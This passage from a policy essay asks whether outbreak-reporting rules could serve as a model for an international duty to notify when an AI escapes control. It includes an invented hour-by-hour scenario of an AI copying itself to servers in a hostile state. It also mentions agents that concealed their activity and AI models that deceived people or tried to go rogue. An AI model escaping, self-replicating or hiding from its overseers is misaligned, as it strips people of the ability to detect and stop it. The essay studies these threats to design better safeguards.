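The government may not know that anything has happened. Many doctors, nurses and laboratories can notice an outbreak, but the first evidence of an escaped AI may be in one company's logs. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the data on AI capabilities and failures. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control*, the companies have honestly reported several cases in which their models deceived people or tried to go rogue. But they chose which cases to publish and when. A treaty between governments cannot speed up a warning that a company has not yet given its own government.

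The AI may also hide deliberately, perhaps using what it reads in the developer's emails, whereas a virus can escape detection only by chance. Some of the agents in the July attack tried to conceal their activity, and a more capable system might do so better. The developer would then resemble Congo before its 2026 Ebola declaration, and would need better monitoring more than a shorter reporting deadline.

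The deadlines in the health rules suit outbreaks that develop over weeks, so even a day may be too long for reporting a rogue AI. Early COVID-19 cases in China doubled about every four days, so a 24-hour delay meant roughly 19% more cases. If an AI doubled its number of copies every hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, though it would probably run out of computers first, and nobody knows a realistic rate.

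No organisation like WHO exists to receive or check warnings about a rogue AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that international bodies lack the technical skill and power to act. The health system has a similar limit, because WHO could not enter a Chinese hospital or a Russian laboratory without permission. The larger difference is that WHO has a neutral office to receive reports and staff who collect rumours and ask governments about them, while AI governance has neither.

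The natural recipient of a warning about a rogue AI is a rival country. Matthew Kroenig, in a Foreign Policy article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *World Roundup*, calls cooperation with China on AI control a fantasy and argues that Washington should push ahead until it can trust Beijing. A government that shares his view would expect its rival to exploit any warning. By contrast, the genetic sequence of a virus helps other countries develop a test and seldom gives them a weapon.

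These objections weaken the case for copying the current health rules more than they weaken the case for having a duty to notify. Governments could correct a company's silence and a slow deadline by changing the rules, although a rival's hostility is harder to fix.

### What should trigger a report?

The 2005 Regulations list four diseases that a state must always report, which leaves officials less room to explain an event away. No study has measured whether the list itself makes states report sooner.

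The flowchart by Gomez and colleagues contains a similar list for AI, but one of its triggers, loss of control, is harder to recognise than smallpox. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes, and expects this to happen gradually at first. Staff could argue for days about whether they had reached that point. A narrower trigger would be that a copy of the model is running on a computer the developer cannot switch off, which a technician could answer with a yes or no. This proposal is an inference from the trouble that officials had with vaguer health rules.

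A list also goes out of date. SARS was not on the list in 2003, and the virus that causes COVID-19 was only related to one that was listed. An AI agreement would therefore also need a broader test for what to report. Under Ortega's proposal for the United States, a developer would write a structured argument before releasing a model that it does not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This could catch events that nobody thought to list. But the developer drafts the claims, and the proposal covers only models that are already public, which excludes one of the models in the July attack.

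Past outbreaks support reporting before a state is certain, but they also show that early reports can harm the state that makes them. Russia's replies about the death in Irkutsk show how a state can wait for test results and then decide that there is nothing to notify. India reported plague in 1994 before it was certain, and suffered heavily for an outbreak that it had overestimated. A government will send early warnings only if it can withdraw a mistaken one without much harm to itself. Aviation offers a useful precedent because, as Gomez and colleagues note, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

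A first notice about a rogue AI could be labelled "suspected" and state only which model and servers were involved and whether the model was still running. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the proposed US–China system could carry two types of warning, one about a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and one about an action by the sender's own AI that the rival might mistake for an attack. The sender could give either warning without knowing why the AI acted as it did.

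### How would other states find out?

Using unofficial sources has the best record of any enforcement method in the health rules. Exposure by outsiders also worked to some extent in the AI incidents of 2026, since a victim, outside researchers and the press revealed three of the six incidents.

Outsiders may not have enough evidence to tell what happened, though. In Irkutsk, news of the death spread within a day, but nobody outside Russia could test the samples. A hospital can detect an intrusion without knowing which model caused it, and an AI that has escaped its limits but is still running in the same building may leave no evidence outside it. Companies that rent out servers could supply some of the missing evidence, because they can notice when a customer's identity or behaviour makes no sense. No organisation currently collects such reports from several countries and raises them with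 governments, as WHO does for outbreaks. Governments could set one up without giving it any power to inspect.

A deadline can force a state to answer once another state asks about an incident. The history of outbreak reporting suggests that the state asking will get an answer, but not necessarily evidence. Tanzania in 2019 and Russia in 2026 both replied with denials that WHO could not check.

Verification could work better for an AI that has crossed a border, because much of the evidence is then in the country requesting verification. That country's investigators can compare their records of the intrusion with the developer's. OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched their evidence by 20 July, about a day after OpenAI began to investigate. Neither had to see the other's model weights, so such a comparison might avoid the objection to inspections that Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to China.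 A state could still falsify its records, but it wouldn't know exactly what the victim had found.

### What would a reporting state gain?

Aid has the strongest evidence behind it, from the meningitis vaccine scheme in Africa. A country could not get the vaccine while it kept its outbreak secret. Help with an escaped AI also requires disclosure, because a foreign government cannot search the country's servers for a model it has not heard of. In the inequality, a credible promise of fast technical help raises A and also lowers r, the chance that containment fails, which raises G.

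Help for a country that reports a rogue AI would have to come early. An AI fund that paid for proven damage would repeat the mistake of the World Bank's pandemic insurance, which did not reward countries for a first report. It is unclear how much the promise of help would influence the United States or China, whose own experts may be as good as any they could bring in. Smaller countries that host large data centres would probably value it more.

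Confidentiality is easier to offer, but there is less evidence that it works. No study has isolated the effect of the limited promise in the 2005 Regulations. Between rivals, a promise of confidentiality would protect less, because the sender would be telling the government it most wants to keep its secrets from. The promise could still keep the news from third countries, competitors and the press for a few days. After the Medicare intrusion, Australian officials wanted OpenAI to agree to joint control over publicity, even though Australia was the victim. A government responsible for an accident would presumably care more about publicity.

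Limits on retaliation have a poor record, as the travel bans on Mexico and South Africa showed. A general promise not to retaliate for AI accidents would fail in the same way, and the injured state might not believe the harm was accidental.

The injured state might keep a narrower promise to delay sanctions or counterattacks for a fixed number of hours, provided the warning arrived before that state had noticed the intrusion and proved correct. This would reward only the early, accurate warnings that the agreement is meant to produce. Rivals can agree on conduct in dangerous encounters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their navies in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but that precedent does not show that they would hold back after real damage.

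### Whistle-blowers and penalties

Three doctors, Jiang Yanyong, Ali Mohamed Zaki and Li Wenliang, spoke up about SARS, MERS and COVID-19 respectively. All took risks that the Regulations did nothing to reduce. These cases don't show how many other doctors stayed silent out of fear, and nobody has tested whether legal protection would have led more of them to speak up.

Protecting people who report may matter more for AI than for outbreaks because so few people see the evidence. If only a dozen engineers know that a model has escaped, each one who stays silent removes a large share of the possible sources. They would need a government office they could contact directly, without their managers' approval. California now has such an office and protects some employees, but secrecy laws would probably bind staff at a military laboratory. No government is likely to protect an employee who takes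 such a secret to a foreign rival, so the realistic aim is to get the news from the laboratory to its own government.

Penalties also seem more promising within a country than between states. Suppose reporting an incident brings a loss of 1,000, and hiding it brings the same loss plus a penalty if it is discovered, leaving aside aid and domestic harm. If the chance of discovery is 90%, a penalty of about 111 is enough to make reporting the smaller expected loss. If the chance is 20%, the penalty must exceed 4,000. A government can raise the chance of discovery for its own companies by inspecting their records, and Ortega's proposal would give an agency that power, along with a 24-hour reporting deadline. No outside body could inspect the United States or China in the same way.

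The International Health Regulations contain no penalties for states, so their record can't directly show whether penalties would lead to more reporting. But the pledges that Chinese officials signed during SARS suggest that penalties can encourage concealment, because the pledges gave officials a new reason to hide cases. A law that punished developers for losing control of a model could likewise give them a reason to hide the loss. It would be safer to punish only the failure to report, and to treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

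### An escape, hour by hour

Suppose an AI copies itself from a private laboratory to rented servers in a hostile state. In the table, the "home state" is the laboratory's country and the "host state" is the country with the servers. The home state has a reporting law like California's, and the host state requires power companies to report intrusions within an hour, much as China does. The two are at peace and have an incident channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up. The events and times are invented, and the right-hand column assumes that everyone obeys a duty with much shorter deadlines than those in the health rules.

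| Hour | With the present kind of channel | With a duty to notify within hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copy starts running in the host state. Nobody knows | The same |
| 6 | A monitoring tool alerts an engineer at the laboratory | The same |
| 9 | The directors learn that they cannot switch the copy off | The same, and the deadline starts |
| 11 | The directors ask their lawyers whether they must report it | The laboratory tells the home state's contact office |
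| 15 | Engineers are still trying to stop the copy | The home state sends the host state a first notice |
| 17 | Neither government knows | The host state's technicians find the servers |
| 20 | A power company in the host state notices an intruder | The company already knows what to look for |
| 21 | The host state's government learns of the intrusion | The two governments compare records |
| 22 | It asks the home state, which truthfully says that it does not know | The host state shuts the copy down, or keeps it to study |
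| 30 | The home state finds the right laboratory by calling each developer | – |

The dangerous period under the present arrangement is between hours 21 and 30. The host state knows that someone has entered its power network from abroad, but the home state can only reply that it knows nothing, which is also what a state that had attacked would say. The period could last much longer, since a company under California's rule might have 15 days to report and might argue that it need not report at all.

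Copying the health deadlines would not solve this. If the home state started at hour 9, took 48 hours to assess the event and took another 24 to notify, the warning would come at hour 81, two and a half days after the power company noticed the intruder. The 24-hour limit on answering questions would let the home state reply as late as hour 46. The health system's structure is useful, including its named contact office and the obligation to answer, but its deadlines would have to shrink from days to hours.

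The right-hand column also depends on two decisions that nobody can guarantee. At hour 11 the laboratory's directors may prefer to spend one more night trying to fix the problem. At hour 12 the home state's ministers may reason that notifying would give their rival a valuable model. The model is already on the rival's servers, so they should think discovery likely. With the AI figures used earlier and an 80% chance of discovery, they would report if they put G at 1,000 but not if they put it at 100, where the threshold was 88%. The duty would give ministers more to lose by staying silent, but those who were sure of containing the AI could still break it.

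A contact office would matter as much as the deadline. If the home state sent its notice to the wrong address at hour 15, and it sat unseen for 36 hours, as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare files did, nobody would read it until hour 51.

### The same escape in wartime

If the two states are at war, almost every quantity in the inequality changes. The home state has little trust or trade left to lose, so S is close to zero. It cannot expect help, so A is also close to zero. The loss from disclosure grows because the enemy may turn the model against the home state. Ministers may even welcome the damage to the enemy's power network. With invented figures of L = 4,000, A = 0, S = 0 and G = 100, reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds 97.5%. Wartime censors made a similar choice in 1918 when they suppressed news of influenza.

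With the kind of channel that exists today, the home state would probably say nothing. It would break no obligation, because neither government has promised to use the line. A binding duty would make its silence illegal but might not change its decision. In 2023, during its war against Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on openness about armed forces. The US–Soviet hotline worked during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, but the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other in those wars.

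The exception would be an escape that threatened both sides, for instance by reaching nuclear command systems. If the home state put G at 5,000, it would gain by sending a warning even with no chance of discovery. But its enemy would have trouble believing the warning. A host state that was 95% sure of a deliberate attack beforehand would still put the chance at about 61% afterward. In peacetime, the same warning would have lowered the host state's estimate from 70% to 16%.

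A neutral government could pass the message on, as WHO does for health reports, but this would delay it by hours. The sender could also name the servers and say how to recognise the copy of the AI, so that the host state could search its own machines without having to trust an enemy.
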